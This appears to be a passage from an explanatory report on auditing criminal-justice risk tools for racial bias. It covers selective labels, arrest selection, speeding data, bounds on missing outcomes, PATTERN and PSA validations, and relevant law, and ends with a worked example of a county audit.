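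Selective labels had a fairly small effect on the audit. When Arnold and colleagues repeated it on released defendants only, the gap was 1.2 points smaller, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. This is probably partly because New York releases most defendants, so only about a quarter of the outcomes were missing. A court that detained half of its defendants could get a very different result.

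Human judges also treated the groups unequally. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) attributed two-thirds of the difference between the groups' release rates in New York to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions, and the rest to differences in misconduct risk.

A later paper asks where a gap in scores comes from and how to remove it. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), the researchers examined tools that add up weighted inputs. For such a tool,

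gap in scores = sum over all inputs of (weight × gap in that input),

where both gaps compare Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. If a past felony conviction adds 10 points to the predicted risk, and is 6 percentage points more common among Black defendants than among white defendants with the same potential, it adds 0.6 points to the gap. Subtracting the racial gap from each input before fitting the model removes the gap in scores. The gaps in the inputs themselves have to come from the lenient-judge method, because nobody knows the misconduct potential of detained people.

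In 567,687 cases from the same years, an ordinary model with 12 inputs gave Black defendants scores 2.5 points (8%) higher than white defendants with the same potential. Correcting for selective labels reduced the model's average squared error by about 12.5% but left the gap at 2.7 points. Adjusting the inputs as well removed the gap and kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy. The gap in the model corrected only for selective labels depends somewhat on how the researchers extended the trend across judges, and was 2.1 points with a straight line and 4.2 with a quadratic curve.

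The adjustment uses race explicitly, so it faces the same legal difficulty as other corrections by race. It also works fairly well without the judges. When the researchers adjusted the inputs using only released defendants, the remaining gap was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A court with too few judges for the full method could still remove most of the disparity if its detained defendants differ from its released ones in roughly the way New York's did.

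These studies estimate the missing outcomes of detained defendants, but they cover only people who had already been arrested and charged. They also rely on recorded outcomes, so people who reoffend without being caught count as not having reoffended, however lenient the judge. If police arrest Black reoffenders more readily than white ones, white defendants offend more than Black defendants with the same potential for rearrest. The racial gap among people who offend equally would then be larger than the measured gap.

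A court could avoid extrapolating from a trend by running an experiment, in which it releases a random sample of the defendants whom judges would otherwise detain and observes what happens. In lending, Valdrighi and colleagues designed an algorithm that accepts some applicants partly to learn from them. A court that tried this would risk other people's safety, whereas a bank risks its own money.

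### Officers who arrest more readily

*Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force* (Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst, 2025) applies the same idea one stage earlier. It uses differences between officers to estimate the racial make-up of everyone police could have arrested, including the people they let go.

Suppose each officer on a beat meets 1,000 people whom at least one of the officers would arrest, and half of these people are Black. A selective officer arrests 60 of the 500 Black people and 40 of the 500 others, so 60% of that officer's arrestees are Black. The most active officer arrests all 1,000, of whom 50% are Black. An analyst with only the arrest records can therefore learn the racial make-up of the whole group from the most active officer's arrests.

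Goncalves and colleagues used records of about 2.2 million shifts by nearly 5,000 officers, from Chicago in 2012 to 2015 and Seattle in 2019 to 2022. They compared each officer's arrests per shift with those of officers working in the same area at the same time. Officers who made more arrests made a larger share of them for minor offences, and a smaller share of the people they arrested were Black. Black people were 56% of all arrestees but about 49% of those arrested by the most active 1% of officers. The 49% is the estimated Black share of potential arrestees, meaning everyone whom at least one officer would arrest.

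These shares imply that a Black potential arrestee was about 1.3 times as likely to be arrested as a non-Black one. The difference carries through to the use of force:

| | Black | Non-Black |
|---|---|---|
| Potential arrestees whom police arrest | 12.6% | 9.6% |
| Arrestees who face force | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Potential arrestees who are arrested and face force | 0.36% | 0.22% |

Among arrestees, Black people were 24% more likely than others to face force. Among potential arrestees, they were 64% more likely. Goncalves and colleagues also express the correction in percentage points, on the scale of the original arrest data:

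corrected gap = recorded gap + (1 − r) × force rate for non-Black arrestees,

where r is a non-Black potential arrestee's chance of arrest divided by a Black one's, here 0.76. The recorded gap is 0.55 points, so the corrected gap is 0.55 + 0.24 × 2.3, or 1.1 points. Correcting for selection doubles it. Differences in age, sex and type of offence account for about 30% of the corrected gap.

The method works only if officers with the same assignment encounter the same potential arrestees and the most active officers arrest everyone whom any colleague would arrest. If the most active officers spend their shifts on shoplifters and ignore people whom a drug squad would pick up, their arrestees do not represent the whole group. Estimates based on lenient judges do not require such a condition, because courts already have a record of every defendant.

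Goncalves and colleagues tested the two assumptions together. If both hold, an officer who arrests 99% as many people as the most active officer must have almost the same racial mix of arrestees. The data passed the test, but the test is weak. Any racial mix would pass for an officer who makes a tenth as many arrests as the most active officer, and on average officers arrest only about a tenth of the potential arrestees they meet.

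The size of the correction is uncertain too. Under the most cautious treatment of measurement error, the Black share of potential arrestees is 54% and the corrected gap in force is 0.8 points. At the other extreme, the share is 41% and the gap is 1.6 points. Every version of the corrected gap is larger than the gap in the arrest records. The pattern among officers was similar in both cities.

Potential arrestees are not the same as offenders. If every officer in a city would arrest Black people on weaker grounds than white people, the most active officers would too, and the method would count the extra people as properly at risk of arrest. Goncalves and colleagues found some evidence against this. Among potential arrestees whom police did not arrest, Black and non-Black people were similar in age, sex and suspected offence. But these broad categories are a poor guide to the strength of the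 evidence against each person.

Researchers can apply the same correction to later stages if they assume that arrests are equally selective elsewhere. In data from Philadelphia and Miami, judges detained Black arrestees about 5 percentage points more often than white arrestees. Goncalves and colleagues calculate a corrected gap of 17.5 points. This figure is rough because the correction was estimated in other places, but it suggests that studies of bail may miss much of the disparity if they begin with people in court. The correction did not change the conclusion for police shootings in Houston, where Roland Fryer had found no bias against Black people. It moved the estimates towards zero but did not produce a clear gap in the other direction.

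### Measuring offences without the police

Speeding is one of the few offences that a machine can record whether or not an officer is watching. Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*, used location data from 270,000 drivers in ten US cities, covering about 25 million trips in 2019 and early 2020. For each police beat, they calculated the share of driving time spent at least 15 km/h over the limit. They then compared these shares with data on nearly 800,000 police stops for speeding.

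The amount of speeding was almost unrelated to who lived in a neighbourhood, but enforcement was related to it, in ways that varied by city. On average, a beat where 75% of residents were not white had about 20% more speeding stops than one where 75% were white, after adjusting for how people drove. The same comparison implies nearly three times as many stops in Mesa, Arizona, and about 45% fewer in Houston. In every city, more than half of the stops took place in areas that housed 10% of the population, so a police department can create or reverse a racial disparity through its choice of a few roads.

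Cai and colleagues did not know the race of the drivers in the location data. They could show that police enforced the law more heavily in some neighbourhoods, but not that police treated two drivers on the same road differently. Testing for that requires the speed and race of each driver.

Aggarwal, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, studied 222,838 Florida drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing company whose app reports a driver's position and speed every ten seconds. They matched these data from 2017 to 2020 with the state's records of speeding violations, according to Beckwith's *Rideshare data reveal discriminatory policing for speeding in Florida*, a summary from the publisher of the journal *Science*. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to get a ticket than white drivers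 travelling at the same speed, and their fines were 23% to 34% higher.

Differences in driving do not seem to explain this. The study found no discernible racial difference in speeding, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025). Accident and reoffence rates did not differ significantly either. In a commentary, *New data fill long-standing gaps in the study of policing*, Dean Knox and Jonathan Mummolo point out that researchers can rarely compare people in otherwise identical circumstances. The Lyft data come unusually close to allowing that comparison because they start with driving rather than police stops. The 24% to 33% figure therefore includes any bias in whom officers pull over, which a study of stops would miss.

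The Lyft study measures the ratio of two groups' chances of being caught for the same offence. It covers drivers whom police never stopped and speeding that nobody else recorded, so it fills both gaps in the data for speeding. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, cautions that the findings may not apply to other drivers or other states. A more serious limit is that risk tools do not try to predict speeding tickets. ProPublica, for example, left traffic tickets out of its measure of rearrest. Phones do not record burglaries or assaults in the same way, and a ratio of 1.3 for speeding in Florida does not establish the ratio for theft in Chicago.

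### Ranges instead of single estimates

When cases are not randomly assigned and no outside measurement exists, an analyst can still use the data to rule out some answers. The limits for hidden reoffenders worked this way. Selective labels are easier to handle in one respect, because a court knows exactly which outcomes are missing.

The middle judge in the earlier example released 700 people. Of the 525 who committed no misconduct, the tool had flagged 77, a false positive rate of 15%. The judge detained the other 300 people, and the tool had flagged 153 of them. If all the flagged detainees would have committed misconduct if released and none of the unflagged detainees would have, the false positive rate for all 1,000 defendants is 77 out of 672, or 11%. If the reverse is true, the rate is 230 out of 678, or 34%. Narrowing this range requires further assumptions.

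Most people would accept some further assumption. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, let the analyst state how far the missing people may differ from the others. For each kind of defendant, the analyst sets a lower and an upper limit on

misconduct rate if detained people were released − misconduct rate of released people.

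Setting both limits to zero means assuming that judges knew nothing beyond the recorded facts, which is the assumption behind reweighting. Suppose instead that judges knew more, and that detained people were therefore 0 to 25 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than released people with the same flag. The false positive rate in the example is then between 17% and 23%, so the 15% found among released people is too low under this assumption.

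Analysts can use data to set limits on the missing outcomes rather than guess them. If cases are assigned to judges by chance, the records of lenient judges limit what strict judges' defendants could have done if released. Analysts may also have a related outcome that is visible for everyone, such as when a bank can see whether a rejected applicant defaulted on another loan. Limits on error rates are harder to calculate than limits on a simple average, because the missing outcomes change both the numerator and the denominator. Rambachan and colleagues show how to find the exact limits and estimate them from data with many inputs. Their method requires that every kind of person had some chance of release.

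A range can also show how fragile a conclusion is. Suppose judges released 80% of white defendants, who had a misconduct rate of 25%, and 60% of Black defendants, who had a rate of 30%. If detained people were no riskier than released ones, the overall rate would be 5 points higher for Black defendants. That difference would disappear if the assumption still held for Black defendants but detained white defendants were 25 points riskier than released ones (25 + 0.2 × 25 = 30). Rambachan and colleagues call such a tipping point the breakdown level. Readers can then judge whether a 25-point difference between detained and released white defendants is plausible.

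The researchers tested the method on personal loans from a large Australian bank. In an analysis that ignored unrecorded information, a credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. The researchers calculated how much unrecorded information would be needed to erase that difference. They also found that different assumptions considerably changed which applicants looked like bad risks. They did not apply the method to bail, so their results don't show how wide the ranges would be for a court's own data.

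Some decisions can be made even when the range of possible estimates is wide. US employment law can forbid a selection method if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer equally well, and regulators may ask a similar question about a risk tool. Liu and colleagues show that missing outcomes sometimes make no difference to the answer. For example, a tool might flag every defendant of a certain kind, 100 from each of two equally large groups. In each group, judges released 90 of the 100, and 10 of those 90 committed misconduct. Flagging all of these defendants causes at least 80 errors per group, because 80 of the released people committed no misconduct. Flagging none would cause at most 20, even if all 10 detained people would have committed misconduct. Flagging none is therefore more accurate for both groups and leaves the gap between their shares of flagged people unchanged, whatever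 the detained people would have done.

Real cases are harder because a change that helps one group may harm the other, and because the same missing outcomes affect the existing tool and every possible replacement. Comparing the existing tool's worst case with a replacement's best case would be a mistake, because the two cases may assume that the same detained person would behave in opposite ways. Liu and colleagues therefore compare all the tools under one set of missing outcomes at a time, and reduce the search over all possible sets to a manageable calculation. Their October 2026 draft does not yet include an application to data.

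Such bounds can cover detained defendants, because courts have their files, but not people the police passed by or offences that nobody recorded.

### Why the estimates do not add up to an error rate

A false positive rate depends on two facts about the same person, the score and the later behaviour. Researchers could combine these methods, using lenient judges to estimate the outcomes of detained people, active officers to describe potential arrestees, and surveys or phone data to count offences. But knowing how many people there are of each race, or how many of them offend, does not show which of them the tool would flag.

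In a hypothetical group of 1,000 potential arrestees, police arrest 100. Of those arrested, 60 do not reoffend, and the tool flags 18 of those 60, a false positive rate of 30%. A perfect survey then shows that 540 of the other 900 will also commit no crime. If the tool scored all 1,000, its false positive rate could be anything from 3% (18 out of 600) to 93% (558 out of 600), because the survey doesn't show how the tool would score the 540. To narrow the range, researchers would need the age, record and other inputs of people who had never been arrested, along with an honest account of what each person did.

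The chance of being arrested and then wrongly flagged is easier to estimate, because it does not require scores for people whom police do not arrest. In ProPublica's 2013 and 2014 data from Broward County, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. In Chicago and Seattle, Black potential arrestees were 1.3 times as likely as all others to enter the data. If the same ratio held between Black and white potential arrestees in Broward County who would not be rearrested, the Black members of that group would be 2.5 times as likely as the white members to be arrested and wrongly flagged. However, the 1.3 ratio comes from other cities, is not a comparison with white people alone, and includes people who would be rearrested. The 1.9 ratio would still be distorted by people who reoffended without being caught.

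## What an audit of a criminal-justice tool should measure and report

Agencies that use a risk tool often commission a validation, a study of whether its scores predict recorded outcomes equally well for different groups, and whether they predict them at all. Validations are a useful check on academic research, which depends heavily on data from one county. *Efficiency vs. Equity* (Atkinson and Casagrande, 2026) reviewed 56 studies of algorithmic risk assessment in the United States. It found that 79% of them concluded that artificial intelligence can or does contribute to bias, but that this result relied on few real-world datasets, most notably the COMPAS data from Broward County. Validations cover other tools and more recent records, but they too start with people whom police have already arrested.

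### What validations report now

PATTERN, the US federal prison system's risk tool, affects how soon people can leave prison. Eligible prisoners whom it consistently rates as minimum or low risk can earn 15 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days in approved programmes, while other eligible prisoners earn 10. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. PATTERN came into use only in 2020, so the researchers calculated the scores these people would have had.

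The main outcome was any new arrest or return to federal prison within three years. Arrests for traffic offences other than drunk driving did not count. The table gives the results for men, counting those rated medium or high risk as flagged.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested or returned to prison | 43% | 50% | 42% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 23% | 41% |
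| False negative rate | 37% | 23% | 39% | 25% |
| Positive predictive value | 72% | 66% | 66% | 83% |
| Recorded outcome, compared with white men with the same score | – | 6.6 points lower | 4.3 points lower | 12.5 points higher |

PATTERN's false positive rate for Black men was about twice its rate for white men, as ProPublica found for COMPAS. But PATTERN's flags were also less reliable for Black men than for white men, and flag reliability is the measure that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. The National Institute of Justice gives most weight to the last row, which shows that the tool overstates the risk of rearrest for Black and Hispanic men relative to white men. It also overstates the risk for Black women, flagging 21% of them and 20% of white women, although 27% of Black women and 34% of white women were rearrested or returned to prison.

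PATTERN's separate score for violence errs in the opposite direction. Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely to have a new violent arrest than white men with the same score. The definition of violence includes weapons offences, which police often discover by searching people, so this outcome depends more on where police search than an outcome limited to assault, robbery, rape and murder would.

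The review's chapter on race does not estimate how many people reoffended without being arrested, but its figures allow a rough calculation. The overstatement of Black men's general risk would disappear if police had missed about 980 reoffenders among the 14,750 Black men, or 12% of Black reoffenders, and none among the white men. If police missed a larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones, as the marijuana evidence suggests for drug offences, the tool overstates Black men's risk by more than the review found.

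For violence, the gap would disappear if about 540 white men had reoffended without being arrested and no Black men had. Police would then have caught violent Black reoffenders about 1.4 times as often as violent white ones. The national comparison of victims' descriptions with arrests in 2018 implied a ratio of about 1.3 for each offence, though with wide uncertainty. Differences in arrest could therefore explain much of this gap.

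The National Institute of Justice acknowledges concern about using arrests and hopes to test PATTERN against reconvictions instead. According to *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, it was still too soon to tell whether researchers could obtain the data. Using reconvictions would exclude some wrongful arrests, but it would also miss more reoffenders, because some people who commit crimes are arrested but never convicted.

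Local validations often have to drop far more people from the analysis. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) tested the PSA, a widely used pretrial tool, in New Mexico. They received 53,268 cases but could use only 10,872 (20%), which came from two of six judicial districts. Jail release logs were missing for at least 40% of cases, and some of the others were handwritten. Race and ethnicity were missing for 65% of the cases they kept, so they could not test the tool for racial bias. They still recommended that courts keep using the tool while improving their records.

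The New Mexico study also shows why an audit should check its own counts. Severson and colleagues write that they excluded defendants who stayed in custody throughout their case, but one of their tables lists only 83% of the sample as released. About 20% of the sample had a new arrest or charge. If the 17% not listed as released were in custody and the researchers counted them as successes, the rate among released people was 24%.

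An earlier study of the state's largest county, Severson and Ferguson's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, had better data on race. It used 22,387 felony cases from 2017 to 2023. The PSA predicted missed court dates and new arrests about equally well across racial groups, but its warning flag for violence performed poorly for Black defendants.

*Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), an Oregon study, began with 34,920 assessments and kept 7,077. It used only closed cases and counted each person once. A new arrest counted only if it led to a jail booking. For missed court dates, the AUC, which measures how well a tool ranks people, was 0.63 for white defendants, 0.61 for Black defendants and 0.64 for Hispanic defendants. Similar AUCs do not rule out bias, because each AUC compares people only within their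 own group. If a tool added a point to every Black defendant's score, the AUC for Black defendants would stay the same. The study also reports, for each score, the share of defendants in each racial group who missed court, which could reveal such an error.

In England and Wales, the government tests its tools against proven reoffending, which requires a conviction or a formal caution. The technical appendix to a Ministry of Justice validation reports calibration by subgroup for cases that began between July and December 2018. Good calibration on this outcome would show that people with the same score were equally likely to be caught and convicted or cautioned, whatever their subgroup. A later government study, *Risk of serious violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (2025), examined whether adding data from prisons, probation and police could improve predictions. Adding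 police data could also make the scores reflect differences in policing.

Auditors who report "no bias" should therefore always state which population they studied and which outcome they measured. NAPSA (2024), the US association of pretrial services agencies, keeps a table of validations that records whether each one found bias. The entries for Houston and Kentucky in 2020 are "No", and the one for San Francisco in 2021 is "Yes". These entries don't show how many defendants the researchers had to leave out, or whether police caught reoffenders equally often in each group.

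### What the law requires

The U.S. First Step Act of 2018 requires the Department of Justice to validate PATTERN every year and to ensure that any disparities it finds "are reduced to the greatest extent possible". GAO considers the validation requirement met, although as of January 2026 the latest review it listed was from August 2024. A separate requirement to report to Congress each year on how the Act is working expired in 2025, and GAO has suggested that Congress extend it.

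A 2019 California law, SB 36, requires counties to validate their pretrial tools every three years, measuring accuracy and any disparate effect or bias by gender, race or ethnicity. The law defines accuracy in terms of the risk that a released person will commit a new offence. Counties have used new arrests to measure it, which is accepted practice but can miss what the law describes.

British public bodies have a more general obligation, the public sector equality duty, to consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check whether facial recognition software was biased. The duty also applies to police forces and prisons that use risk tools, but it does not prescribe a statistical test or the population to test.

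Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. Tools that the police may lawfully use to assess the risk of offending or reoffending count as high-risk and must meet further requirements.

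One of those requirements is that the data used to train and test a high-risk system be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Under the Act, whether data meet this standard depends on the system's purpose and the people it is meant to be used on. A bail tool is used on defendants, so data on arrested people could be representative even though they exclude most residents who break the law. Stop records alone would be a poor sample for a tool that guides street searches, because officers might use it to search anyone. Developers also have to look for possible biases and gaps in the data, so regulators have a reason to ask about offences that led to no arrest. But the Act has no rule on whether rearrest is an acceptable measure of reoffending.

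The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to December 2027 at the latest for tools of this kind. Developers and agencies need to check the date in the current law.

### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a county court uses a tool to advise judges on bail. The county has two groups of residents, A and B, and police arrest the same number of people from each in a year.

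The audit should first name the decision and the people it affects. In this invented county, the judge decides whether to release a defendant, so the tool's errors affect everyone the court scores. The county also decides how to police its neighbourhoods, which affects all residents. The audit should also report what happens to people who are flagged. A wrong flag in this county can lead to jail. In Multnomah County, judges use PSA scores to set the level of monitoring, not to decide whether to detain someone, so a wrong flag there can lead to extra phone calls to an officer.

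Next, the auditor should count the people lost at each filter:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Arrested | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Scored | 1,800 | 1,700 |
| Released before trial | 1,350 | 1,190 |
| Released, with outcome on record | 1,200 | 1,000 |

Outcomes are available for 60% of arrested people in group A and 50% in group B. Without these figures, a reader would see only a sample of 2,200 defendants and might assume it represents everyone arrested. The auditor should find out why the court did not score some people, and whether those with missing records differ from the rest.

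After recording the losses, the auditor can report error rates alongside rates per resident. The first three rows of the table below cover released people with a known outcome.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 25% (300 of 1,200) | 35% (350 of 1,000) |
| False positive rate | 20% (180 of 900) | 30% (195 of 650) |
| False negative rate | 50% (150 of 300) | 40% (140 of 350) |
| Flagged with no new arrest, per 1,000 residents | 1.8 | 4.9 |

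Group B's false positive rate is 1.5 times group A's, but its rate of apparently wrong flags per resident is 2.7 times group A's. The second ratio is larger because police arrest 5% of group B's residents and only 2% of group A's.

The court also scored 600 people in group A and 700 in group B whose outcomes are unknown, mostly because judges detained them. The tool flagged 240 of these people in group A and 350 in group B. Depending on what they would have done if released, the false positive rate among everyone scored could be from 14% to 37% in group A and from 20% to 55% in group B. These ranges overlap, so the records alone do not prove that group B has the higher rate. But the ranges for false positives per 1,000 residents, 1.8 to 4.2 in group A and 4.9 to 13.6 in group B, do not overlap, so missing outcomes cannot explain that gap. If the court assigns cases to judges at random, the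 auditor could use the most lenient judges' records to narrow the ranges.

The auditor should then separate violent rearrests from those for drugs and traffic offences, counting each person under the most serious new charge:

| New arrest | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 60 (5%) | 60 (6%) |
| Drugs | 90 (7.5%) | 160 (16%) |
| Traffic | 30 (2.5%) | 40 (4%) |
| Property and other | 120 (10%) | 90 (9%) |

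Drug arrests account for 8.5 points of the 10-point gap in rearrest. Suppose the tool flagged 36 of the 60 people in each group who had a violent arrest. If only a violent arrest counts as the bad outcome, the false positive rate is 26% in group A (294 of 1,140) and 39% in group B (369 of 940). The gap in false positive rates grows from 10 points to more than 13 because many flags in group B had counted as correct only because of a later drug or traffic arrest.

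Zilka and colleagues recommend that developers account for differences between groups in the chance of arrest when they design a tool. Developers could, for example, give less weight to arrests for offences such as drug possession, where these differences are large. An auditor can test the effect of drug arrests by recalculating the scores without them and checking how many people cross the cut-off. The audit should also list the offences that count as violent, so that readers can see whether the list includes weapons possession, as PATTERN's does.

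Fifth, the audit should state how many hidden reoffenders would overturn the finding. Suppose the outcome is again any new arrest, and the tool flagged 60% of group B's hidden reoffenders, the same share as of those who were caught. Group B's false positive rate would fall to group A's 20% if group B had about 163 hidden reoffenders and group A had none. Police would have to have missed 32% of group B's reoffenders (163 of 513). If the tool had flagged all the hidden reoffenders, 82 would be enough. If police instead missed 100 reoffenders in group A, and the tool had flagged half of them, group A's rate would fall to 16% and the gap would grow.

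To judge which of these cases is more likely, the auditor needs an outside measure of offending. Suppose a local health survey finds that equal shares of the two groups use illegal drugs, but police make three times as many drug arrests per resident in group B. Defendants are not typical residents, so this ratio may not apply exactly to rearrests. Still, it suggests that police miss more drug offenders in group A, and that more complete data would widen the gap in false positive rates. For violence, suppose victims say that 36% of offenders belong to group B, and the group makes up 38% of people arrested for it. Because these shares are close, the auditor has little reason to adjust the violent rearrest rates.

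The comparison should use local data. Zilka and colleagues recommend that evaluations examine enforcement in individual areas, including how arrest rates vary between groups and neighbourhoods. A national ratio would be misleading in a place like Memphis or Detroit. If no local survey exists, the auditor can use a range of national estimates and report whether the conclusion changes.

Finally, the audit should list what the county cannot conclude. The county does not know which people reoffended without being caught, or what the false positive rate would be if the tool scored every resident. It has not established that the gap in false positive rates extends to detained defendants, and it cannot say how much of the gap per resident is due to unfair policing.

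An audit should include a separate warning about results for small groups. The National Institute of Justice marks results for which any cell of the two-by-two table has fewer than 30 people. Its sample included 96 Asian women, one of whom had a new violent arrest, so an error rate for that group would be almost useless.

### Comparing the tool with human decisions

An audit that finds racial disparities in a tool does not show that a court would be fairer without it, because judges also make mistakes and often disagree about similar cases. Zilka and colleagues cite research in which statistical predictions outperformed experts who had the same information. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found that New York judges treated Black and white defendants unequally. Supporters of risk tools therefore argue that a tool should be compared with the decisions it would replace.

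In the invented county, judges detained 25% of scored defendants in group A (450 of 1,800) and 30% in group B (510 of 1,700). The tool flagged 32% and 44%. Because the tool flagged more people overall, these figures alone don't show that it is harsher on group B. The auditor should raise the cut-off until the tool flags 960 people, the number judges detained. If it then flags 24% of group A and 31% of group B, the gap is 7 points, versus 5 for the judges. The auditor would still have to estimate how the detained people would have behaved if released, since a wider gap could reflect a real difference in risk.

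Judging accuracy by rearrest can also favour the tool over a judge. Suppose a judge gives little weight to a drug arrest because police patrol the defendant's street every night, while a tool counts the arrest in full. The patrols also make the defendant more likely to be arrested again, so the tool will probably predict rearrest better. But the judge may be better at predicting whether the defendant will commit another crime. Limiting the comparison to violent rearrests would reduce this problem but not remove it.

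A tool's predictions also differ from the decisions people make with it. Zilka and colleagues cite a study by the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of a risk tool that Virginia gave its judges. Adopting the tool did not change incarceration or crime rates, and there was no evidence that racial disparities in sentencing changed. It is unclear how much attention the judges paid to the scores. An audit should therefore report how often judges follow the tool, separately for each group, and compare decisions before and after its introduction. Lovins and Magnuson deliberately left the effects of monitoring decisions out of their validation. Their study can show how well the PSA ranks defendants in Multnomah County, but not whether using it improved anyone's treatment.

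### Weak data and the choice to use a tool

Another objection is that estimates for the full population rest on much weaker data than ordinary error rates do. Zilka and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that the surveys they used leave out some of the people who matter most, including prisoners and people in extreme poverty. A critic could reasonably prefer a precise error rate for arrested people to a rough estimate for everyone.

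This is a good reason to report the two separately, but not to leave out the estimate. Ignoring differences in the chance of arrest amounts to assuming there are none, which the evidence on marijuana and assault contradicts. A range based on imperfect surveys at least shows readers how much the result depends on that assumption.

Better data would narrow the range. In the short term, Zilka and colleagues want researchers to have better access to local figures on offending and arrests. In the long term, they recommend a study that follows the same people over many years and records both their offences and their arrests. It could show how often people with a given score reoffend without being caught, which separate surveys of victims and drug users cannot. It would be slow and expensive, and participants would have to trust researchers with information about crimes unknown to the police. For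 a court system like New Mexico's, recording race and release dates properly would be a cheaper first step.

Measurement cannot settle some objections to risk tools. Zilka and colleagues warn that focusing on accuracy can distract from a tool's other effects and from how the justice system makes decisions. Even with complete data on reoffending, a county would have to decide how many people it is willing to detain unnecessarily to prevent one violent crime. It could also reduce missed court dates without scoring anyone, by sending reminders or providing transport. A perfectly calibrated PATTERN score would not settle whether a prisoner's credit towards release should depend on a prediction or only on completing the programmes that earn it.
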